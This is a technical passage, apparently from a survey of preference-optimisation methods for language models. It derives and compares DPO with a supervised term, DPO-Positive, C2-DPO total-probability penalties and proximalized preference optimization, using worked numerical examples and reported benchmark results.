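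If π puts a lot of probability on a response that the data give no information about, the minimisation can give that response a very low reward without worsening the fit, so π scores badly. A model that puts its probability on well-covered responses is safer, because lowering their rewards would worsen the fit to the comparisons. The best model is the one with the highest score, so the whole problem is a maximum over models of a minimum over rewards.

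No one can solve that problem directly for a language model. Liu and colleagues reduce it to a simple loss in three steps:

1. They swap the order, so that the outer problem is a minimum over rewards and the inner one a maximum over models. A minimax theorem permits this under conditions on the reward class. Because the KL penalty makes the inner solution unique, the model found in the new order also solves the original problem.

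2. They solve the inner problem. For a fixed reward it is the RLHF objective, whose solution π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z_r(x) appeared in the derivation of DPO. Its maximum value is β log Z_r(x). This leaves a minimum over r of η × average of [β log Z_r(x) − r(x, y_base)] + L_pref(r).

3. They replace the reward with β log [π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z_r(x). In L_pref, the two copies of log Z_r(x) cancel and leave the DPO loss. In the bracket, the new expression's β log Z_r(x) cancels the one already there and leaves −β log π_r(y_base | x), plus a constant that depends only on the reference model.

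The result is

L = L_DPO − ηβ × average of log π_θ(y_base | x)

If the baseline responses are the preferred responses in the dataset, this is DPO with a supervised term of weight λ = ηβ. Liu and colleagues call it Regularized Preference Optimization.

The second step explains why the adversarial objective discourages probability on unseen responses. Z_r(x), the sum over all responses, cancels out of the DPO loss but remains in the adversarial objective as a penalty. Giving unseen responses high rewards increases log Z_r(x), so minimising the objective keeps those rewards low unless the comparisons require high ones. After the substitution, the penalty becomes a term that favours high probability on the baseline responses, which leaves less probability for other responses.

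Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and in the only comparison, *a* is preferred to *b*. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once *b* has zero probability, so a model that splits its probability equally between *a* and *c* is also optimal. With the supervised term added, the only optimal model puts all its probability on *a*.

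That answer is right in this case because c is the worst response. But the calculation doesn't use c's reward, so the supervised term would have driven c's probability to zero even if c had been the best of the three. This drawback of pessimism about unseen responses matters most when the dataset's preferred responses are mediocre.

### The coverage condition

The guarantee compares the trained model with any other model π that a developer might have wanted. It bounds how much less true reward the trained model earns, and the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N comparisons. The key quantity is a coverage coefficient for π. For each reward function r in the class, take the errors r makes about differences in true reward. The coefficient is the largest possible value of

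(average error when comparing responses from π with baseline responses) / (root-mean-square error on the pairs in the data)

or zero if no value is positive. A small coefficient means that any reward function that is accurate on the data is also accurate about π's responses. A response need not appear in the data for this to hold, provided the reward class ties its reward to those of responses that do.

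The data have to cover only the comparison model π and can leave out the bad responses a model could produce. Under the theorem, training then does about as well as the best model the data cover, but it isn't guaranteed to find better responses outside the data.

The bound has very large constants, including a factor of (1 + e^R)², where true rewards lie between 0 and R. With R = 5 and 60,000 comparisons, the bound on the shortfall is above 55 even with the most favourable coverage, although the shortfall can never exceed 5. The theorem therefore shows how performance improves with more data and which data matter, but it doesn't predict how well a particular run will do. It also sets both η and β proportional to 1/√N, so the weight of the supervised term, ηβ, shrinks as 1/N, which is not how practitioners choose it.

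### Convexity and the counterexample

The first of the three steps, swapping the maximum and the minimum, requires the reward class to be compact and the objective to be "convex-like" in the reward. Convex-like means that for any two reward functions in the class and any weighted average of their objectives, the class contains a single reward function whose objective is at most that average for every model. A convex class, such as the class of linear reward models, contains every weighted average of its members and satisfies this condition.

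Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that language models do not satisfy the convexity condition. Convexity is a strong requirement because of the substitution in the third step. When each reward is β log(π/π_ref), averaging two rewards equally means multiplying the two models' probabilities for each response, taking the square root, and rescaling so that the probabilities of all responses sum to one. There is no reason to expect any setting of the same network's parameters to produce exactly that distribution.

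Huang and colleagues' Proposition A.1 shows that, without convexity, DPO with a supervised term lacks the kind of guarantee that Liu and colleagues proved. Huang and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient, the average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over responses from the comparison model π. If π always gives one response that the reference model gives 1% of the time, the coefficient is 100. An algorithm has "single-policy concentrability" if the amount of data it needs to match π depends on the coefficient of π alone. Weaker algorithms need enough data to cover every model in the class, including those that put all their probability on rare, badly judged responses.

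The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues' guarantee assumes convexity, and Huang and colleagues show that it can fail without that assumption. They disagree about whether the assumption fits language models. Huang and colleagues have the better argument, since nobody has shown that a transformer's outputs form anything like a convex class.

Their conclusion that the supervised term is "insufficient to mitigate overoptimization" is still a worst-case statement. A counterexample to a general guarantee shows that the method fails on some problem, but not how often it fails in ordinary training. The gradient calculations above do not rely on convexity, so they still hold, and the term still pushes up the probability of the preferred response. But a developer can no longer be sure that this push is enough to keep the model away from overrated unseen responses.

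Huang and colleagues call the result surprising because a related method for online training, in which the model keeps collecting new comparisons, has guarantees that don't require convexity. That method subtracts the supervised term instead of adding it, to encourage exploration. For fixed datasets, they propose χ²-preference optimisation, which changes the DPO loss itself. A later section covers this method.

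### Imitating the initial model instead

Liu and colleagues note that the baseline responses could come from the initial model, which DPO uses as its reference, instead of being the preferred responses. This gives the term a quite different effect on unseen responses.

If y_base comes from π_ref, the average of −log π_θ(y_base | x) equals KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) plus a constant. This is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, measured over all responses the reference model gives and not just those in the pair. It runs in the opposite direction from the KL penalty in RLHF, which averages over the trained model's responses. With independent logits, its push on the logit of any response y is

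λ × [π_ref(y | x) − π_θ(y | x)]

The push is zero when the two models agree, upward for a response that has lost probability, and downward for one that has gained it. The next table shows both versions applied to a model after displacement. C is the preferred response, D is the rejected one, and A and B are unseen.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
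| Model during training | 0.850 | 0.115 | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| Push on the logit when imitating C, divided by λ | −0.850 | −0.115 | +0.970 | −0.005 |
| Push on the logit when imitating the reference, divided by λ | −0.150 | +0.085 | +0.060 | +0.005 |

Imitating C lowers B's probability further, even though it has already fallen by almost half. Imitating the reference model instead restores B's probability and removes only the probability that A has gained.

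The drawback, shown in the last column, is that the same pull that protects unseen responses also restores probability to the rejected one. It would also hold the preferred response down if DPO had raised it above its starting probability. Imitating the reference therefore suits a developer who likes what the initial model does and wants preference training to make limited corrections. Imitating the preferred responses is more suitable when they are clearly better than the model's own.

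The developer also has to generate the initial model's responses, but one batch made before training is enough because the reference model is frozen. With one or two samples per prompt, the loss on a given prompt favours those samples, and the correction is balanced as in the table only on average. The coverage condition also applies to the baseline. Preferred responses come from the data by definition, but the initial model's responses may be very different from the data if other models wrote the preference pairs.

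Huang and colleagues' counterexample concerns this second version. Their supervised term averages over responses from the reference model, which they assume also generated the pairs. Liu and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate the preferred responses in all their experiments.

### The Zephyr experiments

Those experiments date from 2024 and followed the recipes of two openly released chat models of about seven billion parameters. For Zephyr-7b-beta, the researchers started from a fine-tuned Mistral model and trained on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts. For Zephyr-7b-gemma, they started from a fine-tuned Gemma model and used a mixed dataset of about 7,000 pairs. They trained each with DPO alone and with the supervised term added, and kept the other settings the same.

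They chose η = 0.005 by comparing results on held-out data. In the loss as they derive it, the supervised term's weight, ηβ, is then 1% of DPO's initial weight. DPO's weight on a pair falls below ηβ only when β times the margin exceeds 5.3. Even so, in both series the preferred responses ended with notably higher log-probabilities than under DPO alone.

The first quality measure below is MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10. The other two come from AlpacaEval 2, in which a preview version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

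| Series and measure | Before preference training | DPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, MT-Bench | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Beta, length-controlled win rate | 7.19% | 21.15% | 23.28% |
| Beta, raw win rate | 4.69% | 17.27% | 21.01% |
| Gemma, MT-Bench | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| Gemma, length-controlled win rate | 8.35% | 15.36% | 15.51% |
| Gemma, raw win rate | 4.61% | 13.69% | 13.85% |

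Adding the supervised term improves the result in every row, but the gain on AlpacaEval 2 is negligible for the Gemma series. GPT-4 also compared the two trained models directly on 150 held-out prompts from each dataset. The model with the supervised term won 56% of the comparisons in the beta series and 54% in the Gemma series. The standard error of a win rate on 150 comparisons is about 4 percentage points, so neither result clearly differs from a tie.

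The researchers also tested the Gemma model on maths, reasoning and coding. They divided the supervised term by the number of tokens in the preferred response, so that long responses would not dominate, and gave it a coefficient of 0.2. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 49.9% with the term, 45.3% with DPO alone and 45.4% before preference training. The term made almost no difference on the harder part of the ARC science questions (49.8% against 50.0%), and the basic score on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, was 54.2% with or without it.

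The maths result fits the idea that displacement does the most harm where few answers are correct. The experiments show that the supervised term kept preferred responses more probable without reducing quality. This is compatible with the theory, but none of the experiments measured unseen responses, so they do not test its claim about where the probability would otherwise have gone.

### An early test on reasoning

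The clearest early case for adding the supervised term came from work on reasoning. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had a model write several step-by-step solutions to each problem and paired winning solutions with losing ones. They trained the model on these pairs using DPO plus a supervised term, then repeated the process with the new model. Many people abbreviate this method to RPO, which is also the abbreviation for Regularized Preference Optimization. The two losses have the same form, but Pang and colleagues arrived at theirs through experiments.

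Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 81.6% over all the iterations. That gain reflects the whole procedure, including new training data in each round, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the supervised term. The original model reached 70.7% without further training when the researchers sampled many solutions and took the most common answer.

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* tests the supervised term by comparing the first iteration of its method with standard DPO on the same pairs. Without the term, the log-probability of the preferred solutions fell during training, and it fell further when the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on those solutions. Fine-tuning beforehand therefore did not replace the supervised loss during preference training, and the researchers concluded that the method needs the term. The gradient suggests one reason. Prior fine-tuning raises the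 starting probability of a preferred response but does not strengthen the gradient that raises it once DPO begins.

Pang and colleagues also trained on the preferred solutions with the supervised loss alone, without DPO. This made the rejected solutions more probable too, and their probability ended close to that of the preferred ones. The same effect raised "Never" in the three-token example, but here it is much larger in scale because correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem share much of their text and reasoning. Pang and colleagues suggest that this rise in the probability of rejected solutions could explain why supervised training alone gave far lower accuracy than the combined loss.

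Adding a supervised loss to DPO has become standard teaching for reasoning tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the combination by saying that a model trained with DPO learns to tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning, but doesn't necessarily learn to produce correct reasoning. The guide's settings for TRL, an open-source training library, give both losses a weight of 1.0. A later section covers how to choose that weight.

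In Razin and colleagues' safety-training experiment, adding the supervised term kept DPO from reducing how often models refused unsafe requests, but removing the preference pairs with the most similar responses raised the refusal rate more.

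## DPO-P: penalising a fall in the preferred response

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) proposed DPO-Positive (DPO-P, also written DPOP) in *Smaug*. Unlike the supervised term, its penalty applies only when the preferred response's probability has fallen below its starting value.

### Pairs that differ by a few tokens

Pal and colleagues noticed that DPO lowers the preferred response's log-probability when the two responses in each pair are nearly identical, such as a correct maths solution and a copy with one wrong number. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, use Pal and colleagues' assumptions to work out what one DPO step does to each token when the two responses differ in one token and match before and after it.

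In the shared beginning, both the tokens and the text before them are the same, so the upward and downward pushes cancel. Where the responses differ, the preferred token gains probability. In the shared ending, the tokens are the same but the text before them differs, so the pushes need not cancel. The analysis assumes that the model gives each shared token a higher probability after the preferred token than after the rejected one. A higher probability means a smaller gradient, so the upward push is weaker than the downward push. If the logits in both contexts move together, the shared token loses probability.

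Suppose the model gives the preferred token a probability of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.3. The preferred token's log-probability then rises by 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 per unit of step size. (The paper's formula reverses the signs of the two probabilities, but the direction is the same.) Suppose also that each token of the ending has probability 0.9 after the preferred token and 0.6 after the rejected one, and that a single alternative has the remaining probability. The logit of each ending token then changes by (1 − 0.9) − (1 − 0.6) = −0.3 and its log-probability falls by 0.06, so an ending of 14 such tokens outweighs the gain. Later in training, when the preferred token has reached 0.95 and the rejected one 0.02, the gain is only 0.07, and two such tokens outweigh it.

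Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements. When the responses were "Positive." and "Negative.", the preferred response gained probability. When both responses continued with "sentiment", the preferred one lost probability, and it lost more when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

This mechanism explains displacement in near-copies but not in ordinary preference data, where edit distance predicts it poorly.

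### The penalty sits inside the sigmoid

The DPO-P loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β[Δ_w − Δ_l − λ max(0, −Δ_w)])

The penalty is zero when Δ_w is zero or positive, that is, when the preferred response is at least as probable as under the reference model. Below that level it grows in proportion to the log-probability lost. The bracket, which can be called the penalised margin, is therefore

Δ_w − Δ_l if Δ_w ≥ 0

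(1 + λ)Δ_w − Δ_l if Δ_w < 0

In *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024) write the same loss as a ratio of probabilities. In that form, an active penalty raises the factor π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) to the power 1 + λ, so the factor is squared when λ = 1.

Papers disagree about whether β multiplies the penalty. It does in the formula above, which Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, also give. Yuan and colleagues leave the penalty outside the β bracket, as do Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, which describes a Polish language model:

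L = −log σ(β(Δ_w − Δ_l) − λ max(0, −Δ_w))

In this version, an active penalty multiplies the preferred response's log-ratio by 1 + λ/β instead of 1 + λ. Cho and colleagues use the 1 + λ formula with λ = 5 and β = 0.1, which gives a factor of 6. Ociepa and colleagues report λ = 2.5 and β = 0.05. If their code matches their printed formula, the factor is 51, so the smaller λ gives a much stronger penalty. Anyone copying a value of λ needs to check which formula it belongs to. The rest of this section uses the 1 + λ formula.

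### The gradient above and below the starting probability

Write G_w and G_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, as before, and w for β σ(−β × penalised margin). The gradient is

∇L = −w[G_w − G_l] if Δ_w > 0

∇L = −w[(1 + λ)G_w − G_l] if Δ_w < 0

The DPO-P gradient equals the DPO gradient when the preferred response is above its starting probability. When it is below, the gradient gives 1 + λ times as much weight to raising the preferred response's log-probability as to lowering the rejected one's. Training starts at Δ_w = 0, so the penalty has no effect until the preferred response has lost some probability.

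An active penalty also strengthens the push against the rejected response, because it lowers the penalised margin, which raises w, and w multiplies both pushes. Suppose Δ_w = −10, Δ_l = −30, β = 0.1 and λ = 5. Under DPO, the margin is 20 and both pushes have weight 0.012. Under DPO-P, the penalised margin is −30, so the downward push has weight 0.095 and the upward push 0.57. The downward push is therefore eight times as strong as under DPO, whereas adding a supervised term would leave it unchanged.

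In the limit of small steps, the preferred response's log-probability changes at the rate

w × [(1 + λ)‖G_w‖² − G_w · G_l]

When the penalty is active, the preferred response therefore gains probability if the overlap G_w · G_l is less than (1 + λ)‖G_w‖², whereas DPO alone requires it to be less than ‖G_w‖². The λ needed for this doesn't depend on the margin, but the weight needed for a supervised term shrinks as the margin grows. In the earlier three-token example, "No" gains probability under an active penalty if λ exceeds 0.59.

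The penalty helps when the two responses are near-copies. In the same calculation, setting λ = 5 changes the net push on each shared token of the ending from 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 to 6 × 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.2. With λ below 3, it would still be negative. The pushes on the shared beginning also no longer cancel, so its tokens gain probability. This raises the probability of the rejected response too, because it starts with the same text.

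A strong penalty can make the whole rejected response more probable for a while. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe any preference loss by two numbers, its upward push on the preferred response and its downward push on the rejected one. When the two responses' gradients, G_w and G_l, have a positive dot product, the loss keeps the preferred response from becoming less probable and the rejected one from becoming more probable only if the ratio of the first push to the second lies within a range they call the disentanglement band. From their equations, the band runs from (G_w · G_l)/‖G_w‖² to ‖G_l‖²/(G_w · G_l).

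Suppose G_w has length 1, G_l has length 2 and their overlap is 1.6. The band runs from 1.6 to 2.5. DPO's ratio is 1, so both responses lose probability. With an active penalty and λ = 5, the ratio is 6, so both gain. But the penalty stops as soon as the preferred response is back at its starting probability, and then DPO pushes it down again. If training repeatedly updates on this pair in small steps, the preferred response stays near its starting probability. The average ratio is then 1.6, the bottom of the band, and the rejected response's probability keeps falling.

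Cho and colleagues saw this pattern in a small network trained on four prompts with four possible responses each. Under DPO-P, the probability of the rejected responses fell to zero while that of the preferred responses did not change, so the lost probability went to unseen responses.

### How far the preferred response can still fall

Because the penalty is inside the sigmoid, a large enough fall in the rejected response's probability can outweigh it. With λ = 5, the loss stays the same if the preferred response loses one unit of log-probability and the rejected response loses six. Dividing the rejected response's probability by 64 therefore offsets halving the preferred response's probability.

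The penalty is therefore a price on lowering the preferred response, and a pair can pay it. Take Δ_w = −10 and Δ_l = −100. The penalised margin is

−10 + 100 − 5 × 10 = 40

so the term inside the sigmoid is +40β. With β = 0.1 the loss is 0.018, down from 0.693 at the start of training, even though the preferred response has only about 1/22,000 of its starting probability. The loss would be the same if the preferred response had kept all its probability and the rejected one had fallen to Δ_l = −40.

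For 200-token responses, lowering the probability of each preferred token by about 5% and of each rejected token by about 39% is enough to produce these log-ratios.

A larger λ increases the penalty but keeps it finite, so a large enough fall in the rejected response can still offset it. With the Bielik settings and formula, the same two log-ratios give −20.5 inside the sigmoid, which is a very high loss, but that value would return to zero if the rejected response's log-ratio, Δ_l, fell to −510. Cho and colleagues point out more generally that the DPO-P loss reaches its minimum when the rejected response's probability goes to zero, whatever non-zero probability the preferred response has.

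DPO-P still limits how far the preferred response's log-probability can fall relative to the rejected response's. If training on a single pair never raises the loss above its starting value, the penalised margin stays at or above zero. The preferred response can then lose at most 1/(1 + λ) as much log-probability as the rejected one, or a sixth as much when λ = 5, whereas under DPO it can lose almost as much. But the rejected response's log-probability can fall without limit, so the preferred response's can too.

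The limit is weaker still in training on a whole dataset, because the penalty for a pair affects the model only when that pair is in the current batch. In a run with one pass through the data, that happens once. Training on other pairs can later lower the probability of the preferred response, and the penalty for the original pair won't be applied again to correct the fall.

### Differences from the supervised term

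The table compares the weights of the upward and downward pushes at four points in training. It uses β = 0.1, a supervised weight of 0.01 and λ = 5 for DPO-P. With DPO alone, the upward push equals the downward push shown in the third column. The supervised term doesn't change the downward push.

| Δ_w | Δ_l | DPO, up and down | DPO with supervised term, up | DPO-P, up | DPO-P, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
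| 5 | −5 | 0.027 | 0.037 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| −10 | −30 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.57 | 0.095 |
| −10 | −100 | 0.00001 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.0018 |
| −10 | −200 | less than 0.000001 | 0.010 | less than 0.000001 | less than 0.000001 |

In the first row, the preferred response has gained probability, so DPO-P is identical to DPO, while the supervised term still pushes the probability up. In the second row, the preferred response has lost probability, and DPO-P pushes it back up far more strongly than the supervised term does. In the last row, the preferred response is no more probable than in the row above, but DPO-P has almost no effect because the rejected response has fallen so far that the loss is close to zero. Nearly all of the remaining upward push comes from the supervised term.

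The DPO-P penalty stops once the preferred response has recovered, as it should. But it also fades when the rejected response has fallen far enough, even if the preferred response has not recovered. The supervised term's weight stays constant in both cases, which makes the term more reliable against a fall late in training, but also means it keeps pushing the preferred response up when there has been no fall.

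The supervised term favours a probability of 1 for the preferred response, whatever its probability under the reference model. DPO-P penalises only a fall below the probability under π_ref, so its penalty is already zero at the starting probability. This penalty suits a developer who thinks the initial model is about right. It helps little if the preferred responses come from a better model and the initial model would almost never produce them, because it then only discourages a fall from a probability that was already too low.

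Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, using DPO alone, DPO with a supervised term, and DPO-P. The supervised term and DPO-P both raised the probability of preferred responses and lowered that of rejected ones. The supervised term pushed the probability of preferred responses towards 1, while DPO-P kept both probabilities closer to their starting values. The KL divergence from the reference model was 240 with DPO-P, 347 with the supervised term and 372 with DPO alone. The supervised term had a weight of 1, a hundred times the value in the table, so a smaller weight would probably narrow the gap.

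### Does DPO-P always raise the preferred response?

Im and colleagues group DPO-P with the supervised term as methods that "unconditionally" increase response likelihoods. This is wrong for DPO-P, because the penalty and its gradient are both zero when Δ_w is positive. Even when the penalty is active, the preferred response loses probability if the overlap between the gradients exceeds (1 + λ)‖G_w‖². The supervised term does push unconditionally, but it doesn't guarantee a rise in likelihood either.

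DPO-P can raise the probability of preferred responses or leave it level, depending on the conditions. When Yuan and colleagues used it to train Mistral 7B on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of online posts, the preferred responses' log-probability rose consistently. In Cho and colleagues' small network, the preferred response stayed level. A pair's own penalty cannot push its preferred response above the starting probability, so any further rise must come from the ordinary DPO term or from training on other pairs.

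Im and colleagues contrasted DPO-P with their own total-probability penalty. The contrast still holds after the correction, because DPO-P does not limit a rise in the total probability and allows the total to fall whenever the rejected response's probability falls.

### Another method called DPOP

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, June 2026) introduced a different method under the name DPOP. It penalises a response that the reference model generates and has no term for a fall in the preferred response. Results for the two methods are not interchangeable, so if a paper or training script from after that date mentions "DPOP", the reader needs to check which method it means. The penalty in Pal and colleagues' method contains max(0, −Δ_w) and uses only the two responses in the pair, while Sun's requires a third response for every prompt.

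## Penalties on the total probability of the pair

The supervised term and DPO-P affect unseen responses only through the preferred one. A total-probability penalty aims more directly at the unseen responses' combined share, which is

1 − π_θ(y_w | x) − π_θ(y_l | x)

If the pair's combined probability stays at its starting value, so does the total probability of all unseen responses. Probability can still shift from one unseen response to another.

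### Fixing the product or the sum

Asadi and colleagues build their method, C2-DPO, on a general constraint. They choose a function φ and require

φ(π_θ(y_w | x)) + φ(π_θ(y_l | x)) = φ(π_ref(y_w | x)) + φ(π_ref(y_l | x))

The right-hand side is constant during training. If φ is strictly increasing, the two responses cannot both gain or both lose probability, because that would change the left-hand side.

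Their Proposition 5.1 adds a positive margin to this constraint, so Δ_w is greater than Δ_l. Since the constraint gives the two log-ratios opposite signs, Δ_w must be positive and Δ_l negative. The preferred response therefore ends above its reference probability and the rejected one below, and likelihood displacement cannot occur on that pair if the model satisfies the constraint exactly.

The paper develops two choices of φ. The logarithmic constraint, φ(p) = log p, reduces to Δ_w + Δ_l = 0 and fixes the product of the two probabilities. The identity constraint, φ(p) = p, fixes their sum, so only it keeps the total probability of unseen responses constant. The table applies both constraints to two pairs of starting probabilities, with β = 1 and the same ten-to-one odds as in this report's first table.

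| | Preferred | Rejected | All unseen responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, reference model | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.970 |
| Pair 1, product fixed | 0.063 | 0.003 | 0.934 |
| Pair 1, sum fixed | 0.029 | 0.001 | 0.970 |
| Pair 2, reference model | 0.010 | 0.300 | 0.690 |
| Pair 2, product fixed | 0.032 | 0.095 | 0.874 |
| Pair 2, sum fixed | 0.078 | 0.233 | 0.690 |

If the product is fixed, dividing the rejected response's probability by some factor multiplies the preferred response's probability by the same factor. In pair 1, the preferred response gains far more probability than the rejected one loses, and the difference comes from unseen responses. In pair 2, the rejected response starts out much more probable than the preferred one, so it loses 0.205 while the preferred response gains only 0.022. The rest goes to unseen responses, even though the product stays exactly constant and the preferred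 response's probability triples.

The identity constraint has a different limitation. As Asadi and colleagues note, the preferred response can gain at most π_ref(y_l | x), the rejected response's initial probability. They present this as a safeguard against putting all the probability on one answer. But if the rejected response was initially improbable, as is common in off-policy data, the preferred response's probability can hardly rise.

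### From constraints to loss terms

Enforcing either constraint exactly would be hard, so C2-DPO penalises the squared deviation from it. The logarithmic version is

L = L_DPO + λ(Δ_w + Δ_l)²

The penalty uses only log-probabilities that DPO already computes. DPO treats β times a log-ratio as a response's implicit reward, so the penalty keeps the sum of the pair's two implicit rewards near zero. It is largest when both rewards are large and negative, which is the characteristic sign of displacement.

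The identity version needs the sum of two raw probabilities, which for long responses can be too small for a computer to represent. Asadi and colleagues avoid this with the formula

log(a + b) = log a − log σ(log a − log b)

which holds because σ(log a − log b) equals a/(a + b). Applying it to both models gives a loss that needs only logarithms:

L = L_DPO + λ{Δ_w + log σ(log [π_ref(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]) − log σ(log [π_θ(y_w | x)/π_θ(y_l | x)])}²

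The expression in braces is the log of the ratio of the pair's total probability under the trained model to its total probability under the reference model.

Proposition 5.1 doesn't carry over to these losses. A penalty makes deviations expensive without ruling them out, and the paper says that it does not necessarily force the preferred response up. The gradient shows what it does instead. Write S for Δ_w + Δ_l, with g, G_w and G_l as before. For the logarithmic version,

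∇L = −(g − 2λS)G_w + (g + 2λS)G_l

When both responses have lost probability, S is negative. The penalty then strengthens the upward push on the preferred response and weakens the downward push on the rejected one by the same amount. Once 2λ|S| exceeds g, the net push on the rejected response is upward too.

Raising the rejected response sounds like a defect, but it deals with the cause of displacement. In the limit of small steps, the preferred response's log-probability changes at the rate

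g × [‖G_w‖² − G_w · G_l] − 2λS × [‖G_w‖² + G_w · G_l]

A positive overlap G_w · G_l lowers the preferred response's probability through the DPO term but raises it through the penalty, because S is negative. With a supervised term or DPO-P, a larger overlap always requires a larger λ. With the penalty, 2λ|S| > g is enough for any positive overlap, since neither response then has a net downward push. However, the pair must drift before the correction becomes strong. With β = 0.1, a margin of 20 and the paper's λ of 0.0002, S has to reach −30 to satisfy the inequality.

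The identity version goes further in one respect, because a small step on the penalty alone always moves the unseen total back towards its starting value, however the model represents the responses. This is because the penalty directly measures that total. In the earlier example with "No" preferred to "Never", a supervised term could stop "No" from falling while "Yes" was still gaining. Since "Yes" is the only unseen response in that example, a penalty on the sum pulls it back as soon as it gains any probability.

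### The C2-DPO experiments

Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback with four variants of the penalty: logarithmic or identity, each with a squared or absolute deviation. Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged which of two answers was more helpful on 200 held-out prompts, and the researchers averaged the win rates over ten random seeds. All four variants beat DPO, and the logarithmic ones did best. The paper reports the win rates only in charts.

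The researchers then compared C2-DPO on MT-Bench with three other methods designed to prevent displacement, and C2-DPO scored higher than all three. The other methods were DPO-P; Cal-DPO, which adds a squared loss pulling the preferred response's implicit reward towards a fixed positive value and the rejected one's towards the negative of that value; and SPPO, which uses a similar squared loss without the DPO loss. The logarithmic version of C2-DPO also beat DPO on the larger OLMo-13B-SFT, and C2-DPO beat DPO at summarising Reddit posts with GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters.

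The experiments used ten seeds, more than most papers in this area, and the gains appeared on three models and two kinds of task. The evidence for why the penalty helps is weaker. The best variants fixed the product of the two responses' probabilities, which, as pair 2 shows, does not keep the total probability of unseen responses steady. The results therefore support keeping the two probabilities from falling together more than they support holding their total constant.

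All four variants used λ = 0.0002 without separate tuning, so their ranking could change with tuning. The same λ gives penalties of very different strengths. The logarithmic penalty has a constant gradient weight of 0.0002 with an absolute deviation, but a weight of 0.016, or 80 times as much, with a squared deviation when S is −40. If β was 0.1, DPO's initial weight was 0.05, which is 250 times the constant weight. It is surprising that such a weak term made a visible difference.

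### Splitting the DPO loss into an optimiser and a regulariser

Guo and colleagues reach a related penalty by taking the DPO loss apart. Their method is called proximalized preference optimization (PRO). It starts from an idealised version of the loss that averages over every pair of responses, drawn from a distribution μ and weighted by the probability that raters prefer one to the other. Write r(y) for the implicit reward, β log [π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. Theorem 3.1 says that this idealised loss has the same gradient as

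−β × average of s(y) log π_θ(y | x) + ½ × average of KL(fair coin ‖ coin with probability σ(r(y_1) − r(y_2)))

The score s(y) is the average probability that y beats another response, minus ½. It is positive for responses that usually win and negative for those that usually lose.

The paper calls the score part the optimiser and the KL part the regulariser. A calculation for one labelled pair shows how they fit together. Let z = β(Δ_w − Δ_l). Then

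−log σ(z) = −z/2 + [−½ log σ(z) − ½ log σ(−z)]

The left-hand side is the DPO loss. On the right, −z/2 pushes the preferred response's probability up and the rejected one's down with constant weight. The bracket is the loss DPO would assign if raters had called the pair a tie. Its gradient pulls the two log-ratios back together and, as the margin grows, increasingly cancels the gradient of −z/2, which is why DPO's gradient vanishes.

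The tie part contains no preference label, so nothing confines it to responses that raters have seen. Guo and colleagues therefore keep the optimiser on the labelled data, extend the regulariser to all possible responses, and multiply it by a coefficient α. Corollary 3.3 describes the best model under this loss, if one exists. For each prompt there is a constant C such that

π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) = C for every unseen response, and for any labelled response with a score of zero

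π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) > C for labelled responses with a positive score

π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) < C for labelled responses with a negative score

This penalty protects unseen responses better than any other in this section. Their total probability may change, but every unseen response changes by the same factor, so probability cannot shift from a harmless unseen response to a harmful one. The corollary also rules out displacement when there is a single pair. The ratios of final to reference probability, weighted by the reference probabilities, must average one, and the preferred response has the largest ratio, so its probability must end higher than it started.

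### One hyper response for everything unseen

Nobody can compute a regulariser over every possible response. Sampling some unseen responses would be slow, since generating text takes 10 to 100 times as long as training on it by the paper's estimate, and would leave the rest unconstrained. PRO instead treats all unseen responses as a single "hyper response", H. Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which takes almost no computation.

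For one pair, the loss used in the paper amounts to DPO with two extra ties, one between the preferred response and H and one between the rejected response and H:

L = −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) + T(r(y_w) − r(H)) + T(r(y_l) − r(H))

where T(z) = −½ log σ(z) − ½ log σ(−z). (The paper's appendix prints this loss without its leading minus sign.)

According to Theorem 4.1, the best model under this approximation gives each labelled response the same probability as the full regulariser would, and gives H the same total. However, the approximation no longer requires the same factor for each unseen response, because any division of the total within H gives the same loss.

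The results require that a best model exists, and this depends on α. The optimiser rewards lowering the rejected response's probability without limit. If the regulariser is too weak, training can keep reducing the loss by driving that probability towards zero. Let η be the share of the regulariser's weight that falls on labelled responses (unrelated to the η in the derivation of the supervised term). Theorem 4.3 guarantees that a best model exists if

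α ≥ 1/η²

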